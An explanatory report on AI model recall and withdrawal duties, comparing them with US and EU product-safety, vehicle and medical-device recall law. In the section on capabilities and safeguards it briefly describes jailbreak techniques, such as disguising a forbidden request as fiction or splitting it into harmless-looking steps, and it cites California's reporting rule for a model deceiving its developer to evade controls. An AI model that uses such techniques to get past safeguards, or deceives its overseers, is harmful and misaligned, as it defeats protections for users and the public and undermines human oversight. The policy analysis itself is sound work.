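# Duties to withdraw or recall AI models after evaluations reveal hazardous capabilities

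## What is a recall, and who deploys an AI model?

A product recall is a public call to return, repair or stop using dangerous goods that people have already bought. Product safety law sets out when manufacturers, distributors and retailers must stop selling such goods, when they must recall them and which authority they must notify. Similar questions now arise for general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind the ChatGPT chatbot. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

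Suppose a software company sells an office assistant that runs on a model another firm trained. An independent security researcher tells the company that the model, when asked in a certain way, will find flaws in a bank's software and write code to exploit them. Nobody is known to have used it for that. Must the company switch the assistant off? Must it tell the firm that trained the model, its own customers or a public authority? The answers depend on what the company can switch off and exactly what the researcher has shown.

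### From a warning to a recall

A company can address a product hazard in several ways without taking the product away from its owners. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency for the safety of household goods. Its *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021) uses the term "corrective action plan" for any remedial step a company takes, including a public notice of the hazard, a repair, a replacement or a refund. The plan becomes a "recall" when it requires a public announcement and a remedy for the affected customers.

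A recall in this sense may not require owners to return the product. In September 2025 Sunbeam recalled about 1.29 million countertop ovens whose doors could close unexpectedly and burn the user. The remedy was a free clip that helps hold the doors open, according to Justia's *Sunbeam Products Recalls More than One Million Oster French Door Countertop Ovens* (2025). After at least six reports of fires, owners of recalled Frigidaire minifridges had to cut the power cord, write "Recall" on the door and register for a refund, according to CPSC's *Curtis International Expands Recall of Frigidaire brand Minifridges*.

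Withdrawal means stopping further supply, while recall means taking back, disabling or repairing what users already have. CPSC's *Recall Checklist* includes both. The company withdraws the product by stopping production and telling its distribution chain to stop sales, and for the recall it chooses a refund, repair or replacement for owners. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, makes a similar distinction.

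*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists comparable responses for AI models that users reach over the internet. A company can block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, prohibit high-stakes uses or shut the model down. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta shut down its model Galactica after three days because its output contained fabricated information.

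| Response | A toaster | A model on a company's server |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The maker publishes a notice of the hazard, and owners go on using the toaster with care. | The company tells customers which uses to avoid, and the model runs as before. |
| Repair | The maker replaces the faulty part or posts owners a kit. | The company adds a filter or retrains the model, and every user gets the change at once. |
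| Restriction | The maker tells owners not to use one function. | The company blocks some users, caps requests or turns off one feature. |
| Suspension | Shops hold back their stock while the maker investigates. | The company turns the model off until it has a fix. |
| Withdrawal | The maker ends production and shops clear their shelves. | The company stops offering the model. |
| Recall | Owners send back, repair or destroy the toasters they have. | The company disables the model for customers who already use it. |

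Replacing a faulty switch can fix a toaster, but adding a filter to an AI model leaves the hazardous capability in place and only makes it harder to reach. Even retraining may do no more than that. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them.

Recalling a physical product depends on its owners. CPSC had to publish a second notice about Toastmaster toasters with a faulty switch because so few people had returned theirs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can recall it much more easily, because it needs nobody's cooperation. Each answer the model gives is a new act of supply, so when the company stops supplying its existing customers, it withdraws and recalls the model in a single act. Withdrawal and recall are still separate if the company closes the model to new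 customers but keeps it running for existing ones. The AI industry already uses the word "recall" for models run this way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects to "recalling a commercial model", after a government order led the company to disable its model Claude Fable 5 for every customer.

### Two supply chains

In July 2026 Panasonic recalled about 11,480 toaster ovens in the United States. According to CPSC's *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026), a Panasonic company in Xiamen, China, made the ovens, Panasonic Corporation of North America imported them, and Amazon, Costco and Panasonic's own website sold them. Other supply chains also include a distributor, which passes goods from the maker or importer to the shops.

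The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines these roles in American law. Anyone who imports a product counts as its manufacturer, so an American importer is responsible for goods made abroad. A company that puts its own brand on another company's goods and leaves the maker's brand off the label is a "private labeler". A freight company that only carries the goods is not a manufacturer, distributor or retailer.

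An AI product passes through a similar series of organisations. The developer trains the model. A host, such as a cloud service or an online repository, offers other companies' models. An app maker builds a product on a model it did not train. A business user, such as a bank or a hospital, then uses that product. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives real examples. Mistral developed the model Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosted it on its Azure servers. Duolingo built Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, on OpenAI's GPT-4, so its users were using OpenAI's model without dealing with OpenAI.

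The developer corresponds roughly to the manufacturer, and the host to the distributor or retailer. The app maker is harder to place. It resembles a manufacturer that buys in a component, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites a comparison between AI supply chains and manufacturing chains in which one firm supplies parts for another's finished goods. An app maker that sells the model's answers under its own brand and never mentions the developer also resembles a private labeler. Some companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data, and may in effect create a new model. The importer has no obvious counterpart when a customer in one country sends requests straight to a server in another, although the EU AI Act defines importers of AI systems.

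Writers and lawmakers use the word "deployer" for different links in this chain. Here it means anyone who makes a model available to users, whether that is a developer serving its own model, a host or an app maker. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses "deploy" in nearly this sense. Under the law's text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless it does so mainly for evaluation.

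In EU law, a "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that runs a diagnostic tool is a deployer, but the host that supplies the underlying model does not become one merely by supplying it. The EU calls the developer a "provider", a term that also covers a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name, which will often include the app maker. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the definition of a deployer (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*, including the amendments).

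### Where the comparison breaks down

Product companies sometimes fill more than one role, as Panasonic did, and among AI companies this is normal. Stein and colleagues note that OpenAI is the developer, host and app maker for ChatGPT. Teichmann (2026) observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act addresses such overlaps by tying duties to actions, such as placing a model on the market, so that each duty falls on whichever company controls that step.

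*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the relationships among about 9,700 organisations, using more than 13,000 public documents. It describes them as more a network than a chain, because a company may supply one partner and depend on another, and because users' data often flows back to improve the models. The map is incomplete, since the documents omit private deals and cover large developers best. That doesn't change its main lesson for recalls, which is that responsibility for a system becomes fragmented when many organisations produce it jointly.

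The other major difference is that a hosted model stays on the server. Customers send requests and receive answers but never hold a copy of the model, so whoever runs the server can cut off every user within minutes. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) explains that a flaw in one update to a model can spread to the many products that depend on it, and that a company at the top of the chain can make decisions alone that affect everyone below it. An app may stop working because of a decision its maker had no part in.

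Knowledge about the model is also spread across several parties. According to Stein and colleagues, the host and the app maker both receive data about how people use the model, though customers often expect the host to respect their privacy. Users know best what they rely on the model for, but they may be unaware of limitations found by companies earlier in the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that no single actor has a complete picture of how the whole system works.

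The software company with the office assistant can take its own product offline or move it to a different model. Only the developer or a host can stop the other products that run on the same model, and they may not know that they should unless the researcher or the software company tells them.

Even the developer loses that power when a model's weights are open. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and once a developer has published them, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A repository can withdraw the model by taking the file down, but copies already downloaded keep working. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

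### Capabilities, failed safeguards and incidents

What a researcher has shown about a model matters as much as who can withdraw it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep users from reaching something dangerous, such as a filter on requests. Evaluators might test an ability by giving the model programs with known flaws and counting how many it finds and exploits. They test a safeguard by trying to get past it. A third-party test is one done by someone other than the company responsible for the model.

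A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, the user might present a forbidden request as a scene in a novel, or split it into steps that each look harmless. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which elicit some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which bypass the safeguards very broadly and give access to a wide range of abilities.

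The Panasonic ovens help show what such tests can and cannot find. The ovens need mains current to work, and mains current can kill. A fibreglass sleeve was meant to protect the user, but it did not cover the power cord adequately. By the time of the recall, owners had reported four tripped circuit breakers or outlets and one oven that stopped working, but no fires or injuries.

A hazardous capability is something a model can do that could help cause serious harm. It is often useful too, since the people who defend software also need to find its flaws. A failed safeguard is a protection that lets through what it was meant to block. An incident, for the purposes of most reporting laws, is the harm itself. Each can occur without the others. A model may have a hazardous capability while its filters work, a jailbreak may produce nothing worse than an insult, and a criminal may do real damage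 with answers to requests that looked innocent.

According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review commissioned by the UK government, recommends capability evaluations to assess potentially dangerous behaviour and, as a separate practice, incident reporting to gather more evidence.

Laws make a similar division. According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act requires a company whose model poses "systemic risks", for instance because it is very capable, to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate the risks. The company must also report "serious incidents", which the Act defines as events with results such as a death, serious harm to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

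In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk". Legislators folded an earlier version's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that term, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The duty to report a "critical safety incident" to the state generally begins only after someone has been harmed. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

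The researcher's letter describes a capability and a failed safeguard, but no harm so far. Those facts do not amount to a critical safety incident in California or a serious incident in the EU. The duties that concern capabilities fall mainly on the developer, who has not received the letter. A company can still recall a product before it injures anyone, as Panasonic did with its ovens.

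## When must a company stop selling a product, recall it and notify authorities?

An American company that learns its toaster may be dangerous must usually tell the government within 24 hours. It may not have to recall the toaster for weeks or months, if at all, because a recall normally follows an agreement with the regulator or, less often, an official order. Under European Union law, a company with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must both notify the authorities at once and deal with the danger, by a recall if necessary.

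### Who must report, and about what

The American rules for household goods are in section 15 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act*. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires every manufacturer, distributor and retailer to inform the CPSC immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has one of four problems:

- It breaks a consumer product safety rule, or a voluntary industry standard on which the CPSC has relied instead of making its own rule.
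- It breaks any other rule, standard or ban that the CPSC enforces.
- It contains a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard".
- It creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

A defect is a substantial product hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, for example because the company sold many defective units or because the injury would be severe. The company must report a defect that could create such a hazard, but it does not have to decide whether the hazard exists, which the CPSC investigates. The company may deny in its report that anything is wrong, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR Part 1115* (2019), which sets out the CPSC's interpretation of section 15.

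None of the four triggers requires an injury. The information can come from a company's own engineers, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or an independent laboratory, though its weight depends on the case. The duty therefore begins much earlier than the one to report incidents under California's SB 53.

The duty to report falls on every company in the supply chain, so several may have to report the same fault. A company need not report if it actually knows that the CPSC already has adequate information, but a shop is not exempt just because it assumes the manufacturer has reported.

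### The 24-hour deadline

The CPSC's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A company that is unsure whether its information is reportable can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days, which is usually two calendar weeks.

If the evidence becomes strong enough on the third day of the ten-day investigation, the 24 hours for reporting start then. After the tenth day, the CPSC treats the company as knowing everything that a prompt and diligent investigation would have uncovered, even if nobody carried one out. The Code of Federal Regulations ordinarily allows at most five days for a warning to reach the person responsible for reporting from an employee who can appreciate its significance.

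The first report only needs to identify the product, its maker, the possible defect and the risk of injury. A company that reports by telephone should confirm the report in writing within 48 hours. A full report then gives the number of units sold, the number still in warehouses and shops, a history of how the company learned of the problem, and its plans for a repair or refund. The CPSC does not routinely publish reports before its staff have made a preliminary finding about the hazard, which makes it less harmful for a company to report early and turn out to be wrong.

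Distributors and retailers have a simpler procedure. They can contact the CPSC directly, or they can write to the manufacturer or importer about the problem, as long as they send the CPSC a copy. If another company has sent them reportable information, they can forward it to the agency. Any of these is enough unless CPSC staff ask for more.

The software company with the office assistant is in much the same position as a retailer, since it has been warned about a model it did not build. If a similar rule applied to AI models, the company could meet its duty to report by sending the researcher's letter to the developer and copying in the regulator. It wouldn't have to establish for itself how dangerous the model was.

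### From a report to a recall

A company that reports a defect does not have to stop selling the product just because it reported it. The Act forbids the sale of goods that violate a mandatory safety rule, but other defective products can generally still be sold legally until there is a recall or an order. Companies have good reason to stop anyway, since a customer injured after the report would have a strong case against them.

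CPSC staff next make a preliminary finding on whether the product presents a substantial hazard. If they think it does, they usually ask the company for a corrective action plan. The agency's recall handbook also describes a quicker procedure, Fast Track, in which staff skip the preliminary finding if the company stops sales and is ready to begin a recall within 20 working days of its report.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a corrective action plan does not legally bind the company that signs it, and it can include a statement that the company admits nothing. If the CPSC wants a binding commitment, it can ask for a consent order. The company then gives up its right to a hearing, and members of the public have 15 days to ask the CPSC to reject the agreement.

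If the company refuses to cooperate, the CPSC can order a recall, but only after offering a hearing and determining that the product presents a substantial hazard. It can order a manufacturer, distributor or retailer to stop distributing the product, to tell everyone else who handles it to stop and to warn the public. If it finds that further action is in the public interest, it can also order a repair, a replacement or a refund. The company chose among these remedies until 2008, when Congress gave the choice to the CPSC.

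The U.S. Code does not require the CPSC to weigh costs against benefits before it orders a recall. But when the CPSC reviews whether an approved plan is working, it must consider whether the repair changes what the product is meant to do. The same issue could arise with an AI model if a new filter blocked attackers but also stopped security staff from using the model to find flaws in their own systems.

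The CPSC can ask a federal court to halt distribution of a product while a hearing is under way. If it goes to court over an "imminently hazardous" product, it can issue an order without a hearing. In 2026 the government relied on a rarely used provision to ask a court in Washington, D.C., to block the import and sale of Lakkzoom immersion water heaters, which had allegedly started hundreds of fires, according to Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters*.

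CPSC states in its press releases that federal law prohibits anyone from selling a product under a recall that the agency ordered or a voluntary recall made in consultation with it. A voluntary recall can therefore make it illegal for any shop in the country to sell the product, even if the plan the company signed doesn't legally bind the company.

### Penalties

A company that knowingly fails to report, or knowingly sells recalled goods, faces a civil penalty. The company is treated as knowing anything it would have known if it had taken reasonable care. Since January 2022 the maximum has been $120,000 for each violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations, according to CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021). Each unit can count as a separate violation, so a company that has sold a few hundred units can reach the $17.15 million maximum. Violations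 are not counted per unit for some retailers if they neither knew that a sale was illegal nor had notice of it from the CPSC. The maximums rise with inflation every five years, and under the U.S. Code the next increase applies to violations after 1 January 2027. A knowing and wilful violation can also carry a prison sentence of up to five years.

The CPSC uses these powers against companies that report late. In August 2026 the treadmill company Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed to pay $16.875 million for failing to report a defect promptly. The defect had injured more than 70 people, according to a summary from Senator Peter Welch (2026). The payment was about 98% of the legal maximum for a related series of violations, so the agency could not have imposed a much heavier penalty for a worse case.

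Welch's summary supports the Consumer Advocacy and Protection Act, a bill that would raise the maximum penalties to give companies more reason to invest in safety. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026) announced the House version on 20 November, but the bill has not become law.

### A retailer's deadlines, day by day

Suppose an American retail chain sells an imported electric heater. An independent laboratory measures a dangerous voltage on the metal casing of one heater and emails the result to the chain's product safety manager. The heater breaks no mandatory rule, and nobody has reported an injury.

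- Monday 8 February 2027: The email arrives. If it clearly describes a reportable defect, the chain has until Tuesday to report it. The manager thinks that one faulty heater might be a fluke and decides to investigate.
- Thursday 11 February: An engineer finds the same fault in two more heaters from the warehouse. The investigation could have run until 23 February, allowing for weekends and the Presidents' Day holiday, but the chain now has its answer and the 24 hours begin. It also takes the heater off its shelves, although the Act does not yet require this.
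- Friday 12 February: The chain writes to the importer about the fault and sends the CPSC a copy. It has met its duty to report, unless the agency asks for more.
- Tuesday 16 February: The importer files its own report on the next working day. It stops sales and applies for Fast Track.
- Tuesday 16 March: Twenty working days later, the importer and the CPSC announce a recall with a full refund. Nobody may now sell the heater.

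Another shop that had not heard about the fault could lawfully have kept selling the heater for those five weeks. The importer could have shortened that period by acting faster.

### Cars and medical devices

American law starts the reporting period later for vehicles. Under 49 CFR Part 573, a manufacturer must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after the company or the agency determines that a vehicle has a safety-related defect or violates a federal safety standard. Dealers have no equivalent duty to report.

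After that determination, the manufacturer must also carry out a recall. It must notify owners, generally within 60 days of its report to NHTSA, and fix the fault for free. Dealers may not deliver a new vehicle covered by the recall until it is repaired, but federal law has no equivalent general ban for used cars.

If a reporting deadline starts only when a manufacturer determines that its product is defective, the manufacturer has a reason to delay that determination. In 2014 General Motors agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for reporting a faulty ignition switch late, after some of its employees had known about the problem for years. The CPSC's rules make this kind of delay harder because the reporting period starts when a company has the information, even if nobody there has drawn a conclusion from it.

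Under 21 CFR Part 806, a medical device manufacturer or importer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within ten working days of starting a "correction" or "removal" to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a legal violation that may present one. A correction can be a repair or modification made wherever the device is, so a software update for an insulin pump can be reportable even if no patient sends a pump back. If the company decides that a correction is too minor to report, it must keep a record of its reasons.

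A company that took no action would have nothing to report under Part 806, but other rules partly fill that gap. Manufacturers must separately report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 calendar days, and the FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

The difference would matter for an AI model on a developer's server. Adding a filter after a researcher reports a jailbreak is much like correcting a medical device, so under a rule modelled on Part 806 the developer would report the filter after starting to install it. A rule modelled on section 15 would require the developer to report the jailbreak even if it had no plan to fix it.

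### The EU General Product Safety Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/988 has applied since 13 December 2024. It covers consumer products, except where more specific EU law deals with the same risks. Under Article 3, a product is dangerous if it presents more than minimal and acceptable risks in normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

Under Article 9, a manufacturer that has reason to believe it has sold a dangerous product must immediately take the necessary corrective measures, including withdrawal or recall where appropriate. It must also warn consumers and notify the authorities in every member state where the product was on sale. Companies submit the notification through the Safety Business Gateway, a single website that forwards it to the right national authorities. The Regulation does not specify how many hours "immediately" allows.

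An importer has similar duties under Article 11. It must inform the manufacturer and ensure that corrective measures are taken, and it must take them itself if the manufacturer does nothing.

European law counts shops as distributors. Under Article 12, a distributor must immediately tell the manufacturer or importer about a dangerous product and ensure that the authorities are informed through the Gateway. It must also ensure that someone takes the necessary corrective measures, whereas an American retailer can fulfil its reporting duty with a letter and a copy. Under Article 13, a company that sells a product under its own name, or modifies it in a way that affects its safety, can take on the manufacturer's duties.

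Article 22 sets separate duties for online marketplaces. A marketplace must act within two working days when an authority orders it to remove a dangerous product, and it must process safety notices from the public within three. If it knows of a recall, it must directly notify everyone who bought the product through its site.

Under Article 37 of the Regulation, the company responsible for a recall must also normally offer consumers at least two of three remedies: a repair, a replacement or a refund. It can offer just one if the others are impossible or disproportionately expensive. Consumers pay nothing, and can insist on a refund if a repair or replacement takes unreasonably long.

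Under Article 36, companies may not play down the danger in a recall notice, whether by using words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" or by stating that nobody has reported an accident. In the United States, by contrast, when the CPSC orders a recall, the notice must normally give the number of known injuries and deaths.

| Regime | Who | Trigger | Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
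| US household goods | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information that reasonably points to a breach of a rule, a potentially hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation if needed | A report to the CPSC; any recall usually follows by agreement or order |
| US vehicles | Manufacturers and importers | A determination that a safety defect or breach of a standard exists | Five working days | A report to NHTSA, notice to owners and a free remedy |
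| US medical devices | Manufacturers and importers | The start of a correction or removal because of a risk to health | Ten working days | A report to the FDA on the action |
| EU consumer goods | Manufacturers and importers | Reason to believe that a product is dangerous | Immediately | Corrective measures, a warning to consumers and notification through the Gateway |
| EU consumer goods | Distributors, including shops | Reason to believe that a product is dangerous | Immediately | Notice to the manufacturer or importer, and steps to ensure correction and notification |
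| EU consumer goods | Online marketplaces | An order from an authority, or a notice from the public | Two working days for an order, three for a notice | Removal of the listing after an order; a decision on each notice |

### Is Amazon a distributor?

Section 15 applies only to manufacturers, distributors and retailers. Amazon has argued for years that it is none of these when independent sellers use its Fulfilled by Amazon programme, in which it stores, packs and delivers their stock.

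The CPSC brought an administrative complaint against Amazon over the programme in 2021, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *CPSC Changes Rules for Amazon* (2025). The case concerned more than 400,000 items, which the CPSC described as faulty carbon monoxide detectors, hairdryers without protection against electrocution and children's sleepwear that broke flammability standards.

Much depends on the legal definition of a distributor. The U.S. Code's *Consumer Product Safety* defines a distributor as a person, other than the product's manufacturer or retailer, to whom a product is "delivered or sold for purposes of distribution in commerce". Distribution includes holding goods for sale. The word "delivered" favours the CPSC, because a company can then be a distributor without buying the goods. According to Consumer Reports' *Amazon refuses to take legal responsibility for consumer safety*,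 Amazon replied that it was only an intermediary and logistics provider, much like a delivery service. The Act exempts companies that only carry goods.

On 29 July 2024 the Commission unanimously decided that Amazon was a distributor and was legally responsible for recalling the products, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Concludes Amazon Is a CPSA "Distributor" of Products* (2024). The Commission reasoned that Amazon did far more than a courier, since it was involved in pricing, payment, packaging, delivery, customer service, returns and recalls. This gave Amazon "extensive control" over the goods, according to the ruling, as quoted by Consumer Reports. Amazon said it had already recalled and refunded the products.

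A second order, on 16 January 2025, required Amazon to give a full refund to any customer who proved that they had destroyed or disposed of the product, and to submit monthly progress reports for five years (Consumer Federation of America, 2025). Tying the refund to disposal gives customers a reason to get rid of the product.

Amazon sued the CPSC in federal court in Maryland in March 2025, as Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon* reports. Amazon cited the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, under which judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. According to the CPSC, the court gave judgment for the agency without a trial and dismissed Amazon's complaint on 24 November 2026.

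The EU largely avoids this dispute over definitions because its Regulation names online marketplaces and gives them their own duties. The Regulation also has a category for "fulfilment service providers", which store, pack or dispatch goods they do not own.

A cloud service that hosts other companies' AI models may also run the models, bill customers and handle complaints. Under the Commission's reasoning about control, such a host is more like Amazon than a courier. However, the case concerned physical goods, and it is unclear how far the judge relied on Amazon's control over them because the court's order was under seal, according to Cedar News' *Amazon Fails to Shut Down Product Safety Agency’s Recall Order* (2026). The dispute may not be over, since Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying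 that the company was "reviewing our options". The spokesperson also said that Amazon had already carried out many of the remedies the CPSC ordered.

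## How much evidence triggers the duty, and what weight do outside tests carry?

Under product safety law, a company must report a hazard even when there is little proof of it. A regulator needs much more proof to force a recall, and so does an injured customer to win damages. An outsider's test can therefore be enough to require a report even if it is far too weak to win a lawsuit.

### From a suspicion to a court judgment

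The threshold is lowest for reports to the CPSC, which require only information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a reportable problem. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, when there is a risk of serious injury or death, the agency expects a report if a reasonable person *could* reach that conclusion. The company does not need to know why the product fails. One example in the regulations is a garage fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide builds up but doesn't. The fan is defective even if nobody can explain the fault, because people rely on it to clear the fumes.

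The EU General Product Safety Regulation seems to require slightly more evidence before a manufacturer's duties begin. The manufacturer must have "reason to believe" that its product is dangerous, not just that it has a defect that could turn out to be hazardous. The Regulation does not specify how much evidence that takes, so the difference may be small in practice.

Under American vehicle law, a manufacturer's duties begin when it determines that a defect exists, but a federal court held in a 1983 case against General Motors that a manufacturer could not escape those duties by declining to reach a conclusion. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in normal use can be enough for the government to prove a defect, without evidence of the engineering cause.

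To order a recall of household goods, the CPSC must establish at a hearing that the product presents a substantial hazard. The Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that an agency must prove its case in this kind of hearing on the balance of probabilities, meaning that its case is more likely than not to be right. To ask a court for a temporary halt to distribution, the CPSC needs only "reason to believe" that the product presents such a hazard.

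Lawsuits over injuries generally use the balance of probabilities too, but the injured person has more to prove. They must show both that the product can cause the illness (general causation) and that it caused their own illness (specific causation). The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re: Zantac (Ranitidine) Litigation* (2025), a ruling about a heartburn drug, requires experts on general causation to have enough data and to apply reliable methods to it. Otherwise, the judge must keep their evidence from the jury.

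| Step | Who judges the evidence | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the CPSC | The company at first, and the CPSC if it later asks why the company did not report | A reasonable person could conclude that the product has a reportable problem |
| Corrective measures and notification in the EU | The company at first, and the authorities if they investigate | There is reason to believe that the product is dangerous |
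| Vehicle recall in the US | The manufacturer or NHTSA | The vehicle has a defect that affects safety |
| Recall ordered by the CPSC | The Commission, after offering a hearing | The product more likely than not presents a substantial hazard |
| Damages for an injury in the US | A judge, and usually a jury | The product more likely than not caused the claimant's injury |

A product can meet every threshold in the table except the last. If the company recalls it before anyone is harmed, a court has no injury to consider, however dangerous the product was.

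### Why a report needs less proof than a recall

A mistaken recall does more harm than a mistaken report, because it destroys good products and may leave customers without something they need, while a mistaken report wastes some staff time and perhaps embarrasses the company.

Suppose a heater may have a fault that would cause $2 million of harm, and a prompt response would prevent all of it. A report that costs the company $20,000 is worth making if the fault is more than 1% likely to be real. A recall that costs $500,000 is worth it only if the chance is more than 25%. Companies rarely know these figures, but the gap between the two percentages is the reason to set different thresholds for reports and recalls.

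When a defect first appears, a company also has to decide whether to report it, usually without knowing how many people it will affect or how badly. The Code of Federal Regulations urges companies to report if they are in doubt. The regulator may know more than any one company. A shop with a single complaint about a smoking heater might reasonably blame the customer's wiring, but if ten shops each pass on one complaint, the CPSC can see a pattern that none of them could.

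A low threshold burdens regulators with reports about faults that turn out to be trivial or imaginary. The CPSC deals with this by sorting reports after they arrive. A single defective product can be a substantial hazard if the injury would be serious, but a few defective products ordinarily do not qualify if they could cause only minor injuries and probably won't.

### How the rules treat tests by outsiders

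In its regulations, the CPSC tells companies to study seven kinds of information, including results from independent testing laboratories, and does not rank them. A company must evaluate any laboratory result relevant to products sold in the United States, even one from abroad, but does not automatically have to report it.

The company can't protect itself by leaving the laboratory's email unopened, because the Code of Federal Regulations treats a company as knowing what due care would have revealed, including whether complaints and "other representations" are true.

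If a similar rule covered AI models, the software company that received the researcher's letter would have to check it. Its engineers could repeat the prompts to see whether the model produced a working attack, or ask the developer to do so. If the company did nothing, a regulator could later treat it as knowing whatever a competent check would have found.

Good test results carry weight too, but they don't rule out a duty to report. A product that meets every mandatory standard may still have a defect that its manufacturer must report, because standards cover the hazards that people foresaw when writing them. CPSC staff will take the compliance into account when they decide what corrective action to require.

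Regulators care about who ran a test and who might have influenced it. Federal law requires outside laboratories to test many children's products before sale, and the CPSC decides which laboratories to accept. The CPSC can suspend a laboratory immediately if there is credible evidence that undue influence or other interference compromised the laboratory's tests, and the products would be imminently hazardous if they broke the rules. The laboratory then generally has seven days to respond.

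If a company presents a test report or certificate from an accredited body showing that its product meets EU requirements, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 requires the authorities that check products on the market to take due account of it. Accreditation means that a national organisation has checked the body's competence.

This rule mainly helps companies, because it covers reports they present in their own favour. The Regulation gives no such status to an unfavourable result from a university, a journalist or a competitor. But it requires authorities to have procedures for following up complaints and reports of risks, so such a result can still start an investigation. The authorities can then test the product themselves. Before ordering a measure, they must give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

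### When evidence about some units counts against all of them

An outside laboratory can usually afford to test only a few units, and the manufacturer may reply that the others are fine. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* summarises a case about pacemakers in which the EU's highest court considered a similar problem. Two patients in Germany received a type of pacemaker whose manufacturer later issued an urgent warning, because a seal could gradually fail and drain the battery early. The risk of failure was 17 to 20 times higher than normal. Surgeons replaced both pacemakers, and the patients' health insurers sued the manufacturer for the cost.

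The insurers could not show that either of the original pacemakers was faulty, because the devices had been sent to be destroyed before anyone tested them. The only evidence was the manufacturer's own quality control data about the model. On 5 March 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled that this could be enough. If products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court can classify all of them as defective, as Courthouse News reported. The manufacturer must also pay for a replacement if one is necessary to restore the safety that people are entitled to expect, according to the court's press release (2015).

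The court's legal adviser, the Advocate General, had argued that EU safety law is meant to prevent harm, and that waiting for damage before accepting that a product is unsafe would defeat this purpose. Michelmores, a law firm, quotes this reasoning but points out that claimants must still prove that the defect caused their loss. In the pacemaker case, the loss was the cost of replacing the device.

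The ruling may not extend to ordinary goods. The court relied on the vulnerability of patients whose lives depend on a pacemaker. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015), in *Can a normally functioning medical device be a defective product?*, describe the decision as limited to life-sustaining devices with a raised risk of early failure, and were unsure whether national courts would apply it more widely. The ruling also concerns who pays, and does not itself require a recall.

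Inferring from one unit to the rest is easier for AI models than for pacemakers. Customers of a hosted model normally all use the same weights, so a capability that a researcher finds through one account is in the model everyone uses. But safeguards can differ between apps, so a jailbreak that works in one may fail in another.

### The ranitidine tests

GSK and other companies sold the heartburn drug ranitidine, under the brand name Zantac, for more than 35 years. In September 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy that tests medicines, petitioned the FDA about it. Valisure suspected that ranitidine could break down into NDMA, a probable human carcinogen that is also found in trace amounts in air, water and food. It reported more than three million nanograms of NDMA per tablet. The FDA had set a daily NDMA limit of 96 nanograms for an unrelated class of drugs, so a single tablet appeared to contain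 more than 31,000 times that limit.

Valisure got that result by heating the ranitidine to 266°F (130°C), as the Delaware Supreme Court recounts. It found no NDMA at about body temperature. Valisure also mixed the drug with salt in an artificial stomach at body temperature and measured more than 300,000 nanograms of NDMA, but one of the claimants' experts later said that so much salt would be close to a fatal dose. Valisure again found none when it used an amount of salt that a person could safely eat. The FDA concluded that Valisure's laboratory equipment was creating NDMA.

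The FDA then used equipment without this flaw to test pills from several manufacturers. Some pills contained little or no NDMA, others contained more but were below the limit, and some exceeded it. Even the worst contained a tiny fraction of what Valisure had reported. The companies still selling ranitidine recalled it that autumn.

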